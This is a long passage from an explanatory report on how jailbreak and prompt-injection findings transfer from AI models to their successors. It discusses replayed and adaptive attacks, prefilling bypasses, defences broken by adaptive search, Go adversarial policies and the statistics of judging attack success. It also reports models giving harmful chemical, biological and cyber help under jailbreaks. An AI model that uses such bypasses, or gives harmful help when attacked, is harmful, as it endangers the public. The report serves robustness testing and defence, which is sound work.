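Struppek and colleagues also built two new attacks, each of which succeeded 99.6% of the time. One took about 45 minutes to develop and the other about two and a half hours, compared with 15 minutes for the old template. Replaying the old template revealed as much of the vulnerability as the new attacks did, with less work. It also needed only the user's message, whereas the new attacks needed access to parts of the input that an ordinary chat user doesn't control.

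This single template, chosen because it was public and had worked on the predecessor, doesn't show what share of V3.2's jailbreaks would work on V4-Pro. Struppek and colleagues also give no success rate for the template on V3.2, so their results don't show whether the successor became easier or harder to break with it. But one template that works on everything is enough to show that a model's safety training is inadequate. Because DeepSeek publishes the weights, it can't recall or repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

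### One prompt on 23 models

A wider test in 2026 shows that different developers' models can respond differently to the same old jailbreak. A researcher who had written a universal jailbreak in September 2025 ran it on 23 models from seven providers, including many released after that date. The researcher sent each model 179 harmful requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, once in plain form and once inside the jailbreak, with reasoning switched off and on where the model allowed it. A response counted as a success only if the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave it the top score for specific and convincing help.

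The jailbreak succeeded on every request against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on none against Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5. It succeeded almost every time against Llama 4 Maverick but never against Meta's later Muse Spark 1.1. It also succeeded almost every time against every DeepSeek model tested, including V4-Pro. Together with the result for the older public template, this result suggests that V4-Pro's weakness is not limited to one piece of wording.

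The newer models resisted the jailbreak in different ways. With reasoning off, Muse Spark's interface blocked 114 of the 179 attempts, and the rest reached the model. With reasoning on, it blocked all 179, possibly because Meta monitors the model's reasoning. Anthropic's interface blocked about half the attempts on Opus and Sonnet but none on Haiku 4.5, where the jailbreak still never succeeded. Safety training alone may therefore have stopped the jailbreak on Haiku, though an interface can also make a block look like an ordinary refusal.

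The old jailbreak made Opus 4.6 less likely to comply. The model answered 15 of the undisguised requests, mostly on the grounds that the information was already public, but none of the same requests when they were put inside the jailbreak. The disguise itself seems to have triggered the refusals. A tester who measured only the jailbreak's success rate would have recorded 0% and missed those 15 answers.

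### Reasoning on and off

The 23-model test also compared the same models with and without reasoning, and two families gave opposite results. In Moonshot's Kimi family, reasoning reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 99.4% to 23.5% for K2.5 and from 20% to 0% for its successor, K3. K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak in at least 86% of its reasoning texts. K3 was clearly more resistant than K2.5 in both modes, but testing it only with reasoning on would have missed the 20% success rate with reasoning off.

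Reasoning did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro resist the jailbreak. The model accepted it immediately and used the extra reasoning to plan a more detailed harmful answer. Reasoning did help Gemini 3 and 3.1, though both remained vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 26 of the 29 cyberattack requests without reasoning and 19 with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash was more resistant still, but it gave several complete answers with reasoning off. This improvement is consistent with the 2026 prompt-injection competition, where Gemini 3 Pro resisted replayed attacks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

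Testers therefore can't safely assume that reasoning will have the same effect in a successor as in its predecessor. A tester who learned that reasoning made no difference in Gemini 2.5 might test Gemini 3 in only one mode and get a result that doesn't apply to the other.

### What a zero can mean

The prompt's failure on a newer model doesn't show that the model would resist a similar attack. In September 2025, the researcher began reporting the jailbreak to developers that had a channel for such reports. Some may have trained their models to refuse this prompt or built filters for it. Others may have found it independently, since another person published a jailbreak based on a similar idea. The results for newer models thus reflect general improvements in safety and possibly fixes for this jailbreak.

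Developers can also change a model's safeguards without changing its name. In informal tests between September and November 2025, Grok 4 was among the easiest models to break with this prompt. In the later tests, Grok models were much more resistant, and their displayed reasoning mentioned a new warning flag for biological risks. The researcher suspects that the developer added safeguards to existing models. If so, some of the apparent difference between generations comes from testing the models on different dates.

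A further experiment shows why a prompt that works on several models may not exploit the same weakness in each. The researcher removed parts of the jailbreak one at a time and retested it on several models with reasoning off. Removing one component lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the jailbreak still worked 47% of the time. The full jailbreak had transferred between these models, but its success depended on its parts to very different degrees in each. A fix that removed the weakness in one model might therefore leave much of it in the other.

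### Older attacks by release date

A single prompt can give an accidental result, so it helps to look at several methods. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful requests and tried the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and this trend was especially clear within each family.

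This decline could mean that newer models are more robust because developers have steadily improved their safety training, that the old prompts have become outdated, or both. The researchers did not run the methods afresh on every model. To save money and keep the comparison fair, they built the attacks with Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o-mini wherever a method needed a model to work on. For those methods, the test is closer to replay, and later models also tend to differ more from the ones used to build the attacks. The Gemma results show how widely a model's robustness can differ from its resistance to old prompts.

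The problem is smaller for fixed templates, which nobody fits to a particular model, though they too can become easier to refuse once developers have seen them. Franco found that a set of fixed disguises, including encodings and role-play, succeeded on 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the same number against Fable 5. TAP, which can respond to a refusal, was roughly 50 times as successful on Opus 4.8 and 140 times as successful on Fable 5. A falling success rate for fixed templates is therefore weak evidence about methods that can adapt.

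Huang and colleagues also found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones, because the smaller models couldn't follow complicated attacks well enough to give a useful answer.

Huang and colleagues mainly studied automated judges, comparing several against 330 responses they had labelled by hand. One judge identified 98.6% of the real successes, but only 23.6% of the responses it counted as successes were genuine. Another, based on the StrongREJECT scoring rubric, identified just 25.7% of the real successes. Their own small judge, which they used for the comparison by release date, agreed with the human labels 95% of the time. The differences between the other judges are larger than most of the differences between successive models, so changing the judge between two evaluations could easily create a false regression or hide a real one.

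The 23-model test also used the StrongREJECT rubric, but with a different judge model. The test's success rates near 100% on older models show that this judge could recognise successful attacks. But the test counted only perfect scores, so it may have missed partial help from newer models. Grok 4.5, for example, began to give a harmful answer to one cyber request before something cut it off.

### What developers report about their own successors

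Developers can compare successive models more directly than outsiders can, because they have access to both and know what changed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of requests the model did not refuse fell by almost four-fifths. OpenAI credits new training techniques that make the model itself more robust, whereas for GPT-5.6 it had concentrated on the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI also found that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers.

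These gains are large, but they are measured in refusals, so the proportion of harmful answers may have fallen by more than four-fifths or by less. If the attacks in the test set were already known when OpenAI trained Astra, new attacks might also succeed more often than those did.

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, an earlier pair of OpenAI models, whether jailbreak resistance improved depended on the version tested. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, but GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. It attributed some of the decline to errors by the automated grader and the rest to a real regression on some requests for illicit help.

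For these tests, OpenAI removed examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently given safe responses. This made the remaining differences easier to see, but scores on the reduced set weren't comparable with scores on the full one. The reduced test also couldn't detect whether a later model had become vulnerable to a removed example. That is a real possibility, since Gemma 3 and Fable 5.1 both did worse than their predecessors in areas where the predecessors had been strong.

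Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection clearly better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. A new benchmark can reveal weaknesses that an old one misses, but it supports a comparison only if the developer also runs it on the earlier model. Sonnet 5 also refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it refused more legitimate ones too. Some of that gain may therefore have come from greater caution, which a successor could lose if Anthropic tried to make it more helpful.

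### Replayed inputs and fresh attacks

The Gemma and DeepSeek studies are the only ones here that tested the same successor with both old inputs and fresh attacks. Replaying the old inputs missed most of the remaining vulnerability in Gemma, but was enough to reveal nearly total failure in DeepSeek. A successful replay is therefore strong evidence that a successor is vulnerable, but a failed one is weak evidence that it is safe.

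The table lists the two kinds of test separately. Arrows show the change from the older model to the newer one. Figures without an arrow are for the newer model only.

| Models compared | Old inputs replayed | Attack method run on each model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | At most 6.7% | 19.0% → 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 | 2.4% | 33.7% → 12.3% |
| Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Not tested | 5.76% → 2.72% |
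| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Not tested | 2.72% → 8.19%, with a newer attacker |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4-Pro | 100% | 99.6% for each of two new attacks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 5 | 100% → 0% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark 1.1 | About 100% → 0% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 and K3, reasoning off | 99.4% → 20% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 and K3, reasoning on | 23.5% → 0% | Not tested |
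| Llama and GPT series, by release date | Generally lower on newer models | Not tested |

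## Why old attacks expire while attack methods last

A replayed attack can fail on a successor model because the developer removed the underlying weakness, or because the developer fixed the model's response to that one input. Fixing the response to one input is much easier, but an attacker can still search for another input that exploits the same weakness.

### The patching cycle

The bookshop has already gone through this cycle once, when its updated chatbot refused the school-play request but a new search found the radio drama. If somebody posts the radio drama online, the shop can train on it or filter it too, and an attacker can search again.

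Replaying saved attacks can reveal little about how hard it is to find new ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of the prompts an attacker's search produces works on a shop's chatbot, and testers have saved 50 working ones. If the shop's training stops exactly those 50, the success rate on replay falls from 100% to 0%, but a new search still takes about 1,000 tries to find a working prompt. Real training usually protects against more than the exact prompts used, but a replay can't show how much more, because the developer may have trained on every prompt in it.

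Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. How long an attack lasts therefore depends partly on whether developers know about it. Developers have had the best chance to train against jailbreaks in public collections, so a model may resist these better than unpublished attacks of the same kind. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, publishes a record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

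### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

The cleanest evidence comes from the board game Go, where the rules determine the winner, so testers don't need a judge model. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

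Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but couldn't see the weights. KataGo misjudges the safety of stones that form a ring, and the adversary learned to steer games towards these "cyclic" groups and capture them. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move.

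The adversary is otherwise a weak player that amateurs beat easily. But one of the researchers learned the cyclic strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to defeat several superhuman programs.

In this setting, the trained adversary is the exact attack, the training procedure is the attack method, and the misjudgement of rings is the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested what happened to each under three defences.

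### Three defences in Go

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games that KataGo played against itself in training, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from positions with cyclic groups. The original adversary never beat the resulting program. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program, and its win rate rose to as much as 92%. The extra training used 8% as much computation as the defence had, and the new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one.

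KataGo's developer kept adding positions, including some from newer adversaries, and researchers kept training new adversaries. The table shows how cyclic attacks performed when trained or retrained against each version.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
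| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversaries never regained a 97% win rate in these tests, so the defence made attacks harder. But after well over a year of training on cyclic positions, KataGo lost more than half its games to a new version of the same attack. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting a different weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, though this attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

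To test the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits per move, each new defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The final defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attacks it had trained against, so replaying those attacks would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. But the last adversary, trained against this final defender, won 42% of games even when the defender used 65,536 visits.

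A fresh adversary that had not been through the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits by exploiting cyclic groups in yet another way. Its training used less than 5% as much computation as the defender's. The differences between these strategies are subtle to a human player, but the defenders had to learn to counter each one almost separately. More search did help, and the fresh adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

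The third defence was a new architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups from local patterns, a method that would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, entirely through self-play. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

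The original adversary, replayed unchanged, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games, even though the transformer used 65,536 visits. The weakness had survived the change of architecture, but replaying the old attack would have revealed little of it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its blind spots. They can't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

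Go adversaries can play as many practice games as their trainers' computing power allows, whereas someone attacking a commercial chatbot may lose their account. But it should be unusually easy to make a Go system robust, because the program is far better than people at its task, its opponent can make only legal moves, and the developers knew exactly which weakness to fix.

### Twelve defences for language models

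Many published defences for language models looked strong because their developers had tested them on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often reuse a fixed set of jailbreaks or injections that worked on earlier models, or run a generic method such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked 12 defences with methods that could adapt to them.

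All the methods follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the most promising ones to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, querying the target up to 800 times. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model's weights change as it learns what works. Nasr and colleagues also used gradients against one defence and held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

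Most of the defences against prompt injection were tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for two underlying models. The first figure in each pair is for AgentDojo's fixed attack template, and the second is for a new search for attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
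| None | – | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate classifier | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 |
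| Model Armor | Screens text with Google's own detector | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and flags repeated actions | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so testing with it couldn't distinguish a good defence from a useless one. A new search for attacks succeeded on three-quarters of the same tasks. On Gemini, MELON and PIGuard stopped the template completely, but the search still succeeded 89% of the time against MELON and 71% against PIGuard.

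The other five defences did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the search reached 96%. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested. So did Data Sentinel, which checks whether a piece of text makes a model fail to repeat a secret key. Among the jailbreak defences, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised safety prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a form of safety training. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring system instead of defeating the target.

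Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences added no robustness, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That drop could be a real benefit or variation between searches, which they describe as high. They believe a larger search budget would also break GPT-5 Mini. The Protect AI and PIGuard detectors also made Gemini less useful, each reducing the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 74% to 39%.

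Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers advantages that a real attacker might lack, including plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, a confidence score after each attempt. They argue that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

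They left out one important group of defences. In "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, an agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material. If the bookshop's agent commits to opening the supplier's price list and reporting the prices, a hidden instruction in the list can't make it order atlases. The attacks would inevitably have failed on most of the chosen tasks. Such a defence doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so a new one is less likely to defeat it. However, it suits only tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

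### Newer defences and the same test

Later researchers have tried to meet this standard. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a defence that aims to keep a model's internal activations consistent when an attack is present. The researchers trained a separate attacker against every version of five models. The attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the undefended models. The new defence reduced this success rate more than an alternative defence on most of the models, but neither withstood the attacks on a small version of Gemma 4.

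*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) changes the architecture so that every token carries a label for its source, which the attacker can't alter by rewording the text. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 50.71% to 1.44%, and a second optimised attack's fell from 47.81% to 0.87%. The attackers had full access to the model's weights, so these were much harder tests than a replay. But both attacks came from earlier work, and Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods such as GCG unreliable. They recommend methods that work directly with text, which found the weaknesses in most of the 12 defences. The low rates are promising, but they don't yet show whether the architecture would withstand a search designed to beat it.

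### A known attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro

Some attack methods last simply because a developer hasn't stopped them. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports tests of Moonshot's newest open model at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that stress-tests AI systems. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers started the model's answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

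This class of attack was already well known. Struppek and colleagues had used it six months earlier in one of their two new attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In *from safety research prompt to cross model universal*, which compares 23 models, K3 resisted the old jailbreak far better than K2.5 did. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with a lot of further training, failed almost completely under a different attack. This doesn't show that the further training made the model weaker, because K3 might have failed in the same way. But K3's good result on one old prompt would have been a poor reason to expect K3.1 Pro to be safe.

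A successful attack also gives the attacker a more capable model than it used to. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the earlier K3's 33.3%.

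A developer that hosts the only copy of a model can stop users from supplying the start of the model's answer. People who download the weights control the model's entire input, so Moonshot can't stop them from doing this.

### When a finding belongs to the whole system

Developers can change system-level safeguards without retraining the model, so a jailbreak's success rate on a product depends on both.

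Let f be the share of attack messages that pass the input filter, m the share of those that the model answers harmfully, and o the share of harmful answers that pass the output filter. Then:

ASR = f × m × o

Suppose that at the bookshop f is 0.1, m is 0.6 and o is 0.5, which gives an attack success rate of 3%. The shop then installs a better-trained chatbot that complies half as often, so m falls to 0.3. It also relaxes the input filter because customers have complained about blocked messages, and f rises to 0.4. The success rate is now 6%. A tester who saw only the final replies would think the new chatbot was twice as easy to break, although the chatbot had improved and the filter had got worse.

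If a developer puts an old filter in front of a new model, a way past that filter may also carry over, even if the two models have nothing in common. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how models handle harmful and harmless requests. It separates refusals by the interface from refusals by the model, which makes it easier to tell which part of the system produced a result.

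Extra layers of defense add less difficulty for an attacker than the formula might suggest, because an adaptive attacker looks for messages that pass all of them. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several guardrails, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Layers also differ in what they cover. The UK AI Security Institute found that some monitors cover only one category of misuse, so the same product can be hard to jailbreak for biological requests and much easier for others. Developers may also give some customers access without certain safeguards or let them fine-tune the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can remove the filters. A finding about a product therefore applies to a particular combination of model, safeguards, type of request and form of access.

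An attack result also applies to a particular date. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5 before its release. GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3, but the testers still bypassed every safeguard that operated in real time. OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before deployment, so the result applies to a version that the public never used.

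### Measuring attacks by effort

If a determined attacker can break nearly every system, measuring how much work this takes may be more informative than testing whether it is possible. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the effort has varied enormously. When it compared two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

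The gap is real, but the two figures measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. On the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. Part of the 40-fold increase may therefore be due to the known attack no longer working, rather than to new attacks becoming harder to find. The comparison also covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse.

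For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) broke known jailbreaks into their basic components and built a toolkit that recombined them automatically. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack, defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

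| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI notes that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. An attack method can therefore be largely obsolete against one company's models but still work cheaply against another's.

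The $14,000 figure is a different kind of number from the $58 one. A simplified model, which isn't FAR.AI's own calculation, helps to explain it. If a share q of the toolkit's attacks are universal jailbreaks and each attack costs c to test, the average cost of finding one is:

cost = c / q

If testers try n random attacks and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, puts the number of combined attacks at roughly 1,500. If all of them failed, fewer than about one in 500 such attacks would be universal, at the same confidence. The true share could be just below that or zero, so the result gives a minimum for the effort an attacker would need with this toolkit but doesn't estimate the actual effort.

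Individual harmful answers may be easy to get even when a universal jailbreak is expensive. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get harmful help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker without a universal jailbreak would need on average about 71 tries on the first model and 18 on the second. Gray Swan draws its attacks from public competitions, so someone who tailored new ones to these models might need fewer tries.

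The effort an attack takes also doesn't show how much the attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and their ease of use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the proposal to the scores that security researchers give to software vulnerabilities.

### What a price assumes about the attacker

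FAR.AI's main figures assume a low-effort attacker using a toolkit built by someone else. The tests left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Gleave said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. For some models, an attacker with jailbreaking expertise could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The Institute's seven-hour figure, by contrast, is for an expert, and the Institute expects a novice would take far longer.

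These assumptions matter because the adaptive attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study needed surprisingly few tries. When their search found a working injection against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries without a defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. The defences increased the number of queries needed, but only from a very low level.

Automated attackers still had room to improve. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with hundreds of human participants on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations, while at least one person succeeded on each of them. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

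That search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks. Much more capable models have come out since, and an attacker can switch to one without any new ideas about jailbreaking. Since success depends partly on the capability gap between the attacking model and its target, an estimate made with last year's attacking model can be out of date even if the target hasn't changed. If a new model needed a tenth as many tries and each try cost half as much, a $14,000 search would cost $700. An expert's seven hours could also shrink once a program can do the expert's work.

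Better attackers also help defenders find and fix more weaknesses before release. In the nine rounds of training in Go, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding attacks would let a defender train against many more of them, and that this training might eventually cover the variants their own program missed.

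## Testing a successor with evidence from its predecessor

Testers of a new model can usually reuse some of the work done on its predecessor. The developer still wants the model to refuse the harmful requests in last year's test. Testers can check a judge model against last year's human-labelled responses and rerun the old attack software. The weaknesses those attacks exposed suggest where to look first. Success rates, costs and rankings are harder to reuse because they describe the old model under the old conditions.

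### Four tests

Four tests, in rough order of cost, show how much of an old finding has survived:

1. Send the harmful requests in plain form, as a control.
2. Replay inputs that succeeded on the predecessor.
3. Run the old attack methods afresh on the successor, with the same budget as before.
4. Search for new attacks on the successor, using any method and adapting to its responses.

Suppose the bookshop replaces its chatbot again, and the testers can still use the old one. They choose 100 novels and ask each chatbot directly for the endings. They then replay 100 saved prompts that worked on the old chatbot last year. Next, the attacker model that found those prompts gets 40 tries per novel against each chatbot. Finally, an expert spends two days attacking each one. The table shows how many of the 100 novels had their endings revealed or, for the replay, how many of the 100 saved prompts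 revealed an ending.

| Test | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 2 | 1 |
| Replay of saved prompts | 78 | 4 |
| Old method, 40 tries per novel | 85 | 40 |
| New adaptive search, two days | 95 | 90 |

Both chatbots refuse nearly all plain requests, so the attacks must cause most of the other successes. Only 78 of the saved prompts work again on the old chatbot, because some succeeded by luck the first time. The fair comparison for replay is therefore 78 with 4, not 100 with 4.

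The old method still works on 40 novels, so the developer has weakened it but not stopped it. The expert does almost as well against the new chatbot as against the old one, by asking it to correct a pupil's essay about the last chapter. A tester who ran only the replay would report a huge improvement, while one who ran only the expert search would report almost none and miss that the new chatbot is much harder to break with last year's tools.

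Other patterns support different conclusions:

| Plain | Replay | Old method | New search | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Not needed | Not needed | The successor is vulnerable to inputs that attackers may already have |
| Low | Low | High | High | The developer has stopped particular prompts, but the method still works |
| Low | Low | Low | High | The developer has stopped the old method, and attackers need a new one |
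| Low | Low | Low | Low | The successor withstands this much effort, but perhaps not more |
| High | Any | Any | Any | The model gives harmful help without an attack, so attack success rates need comparing with the control |

Of the successors that researchers attacked with both old inputs and fresh searches, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits the first row and Gemma 3 the second.

### What zero successes can show

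Suppose that 300 attacks on a new model all fail. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, which agrees with the rough 3/n bound applied to FAR.AI's toolkit. Even a rate that low matters if an attacker can keep trying.

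The calculation also fails if the trials are not independent. Testers may reach 300 by sending 30 prompts ten times each, but ten replies to one prompt tend to agree. If m is the number of replies per prompt and r is the correlation between replies to the same prompt, the number of independent trials is roughly:

effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 5%. Attempts in an adaptive search also depend on the previous ones, so 300 attempts at one request are closer to one trial than to 300. If 20 complete searches all fail, the upper bound on the share of searches that would succeed is about 14%.

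A judge that misses real successes also makes the bound too low. If it detects only a quarter of them, a measured bound of 1% corresponds to a true bound of about 4%.

Even a perfect calculation covers only attacks drawn from the same distribution as the ones in the test. If testers pick 300 prompts at random from a large archive and none works, they can conclude that probably fewer than about 1% of the archive's prompts work, but they learn almost nothing about prompts that attackers haven't written yet. The final Go defender, for example, resisted the adversaries it had trained against far better than it resisted an adversary trained afterwards.

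### Errors that distort the comparison

A lenient judge can hide an improvement. Let t be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes:

measured rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Suppose a developer cuts the true attack success rate from 10% to 5%. If the judge correctly identifies every success but counts 20% of failures as successes, the measured rate falls only from 28% to 24%.

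A judge can also be too strict. Huang and colleagues labelled a set of responses by hand and found 73 successful attacks. One existing judging method missed all of them but was still right 78% of the time, because most of the attacks had failed. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it can compare two models.

Testers can avoid part of this problem by saving the predecessor's responses and scoring them again with the new judge. They also need to label a sample from each model by hand, because the judge may make more errors on one model than on the other. The revised Gemma results show that the original judging inflated the apparent success of replayed attacks far more than that of fresh ones.

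A change of attacker can reverse a result. Suppose the bookshop's testers now have a better attacker model, and they run both attackers against both chatbots with 40 tries per novel:

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacker | 85 | 40 |
| This year's attacker | 98 | 88 |

Both attackers did worse against the new chatbot, although comparing last year's published figure of 85 with this year's 88 would make it look slightly weaker than the old one. Last year's attacker gives the clearest measure of how much the chatbot improved, while this year's is a better guide to the risk today. If the testers had no access to the old chatbot, they couldn't fill in the lower left cell, but they could still run last year's attacker on the new chatbot. They would also need to keep the other settings the same, including the system prompt, the amount of reasoning and the number of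 tries.

Public tests can make a successor look safer than it is. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can train against public prompts and tune models to satisfy public judges, which raises scores without making the models more robust. To check for this, testers can write new prompts of the same kind and compare the results. If a successor fails on 2% of the published prompts and 20% of the new ones, the published prompts are probably no longer a good measure of its resistance to that kind of attack.

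Replaying only the prompts that worked on an old chatbot can make a new one look more resistant even when it isn't. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of working every time it is tried, on either chatbot. The testers try each prompt once on the old chatbot and save the 100 or so that work. About ten of those then work on the new one. The success rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 10%, but a second try on the old chatbot would also have given about 10%.

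Retesting the predecessor corrects for luck, but not for the bias seen in the 2026 prompt-injection competition, where a model's replay score included attacks first found on that model. A fairer test set would include attacks found on the successor, or on models outside the comparison.

### Tests built from an older model's failures

Researchers have built some test sets from one model's mistakes, and later scores on them show how well such tests work on newer models. Hendrycks and colleagues created ImageNet-A in 2019 from 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The failures transferred well at first. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional network, classified only about 2% of the photographs correctly.

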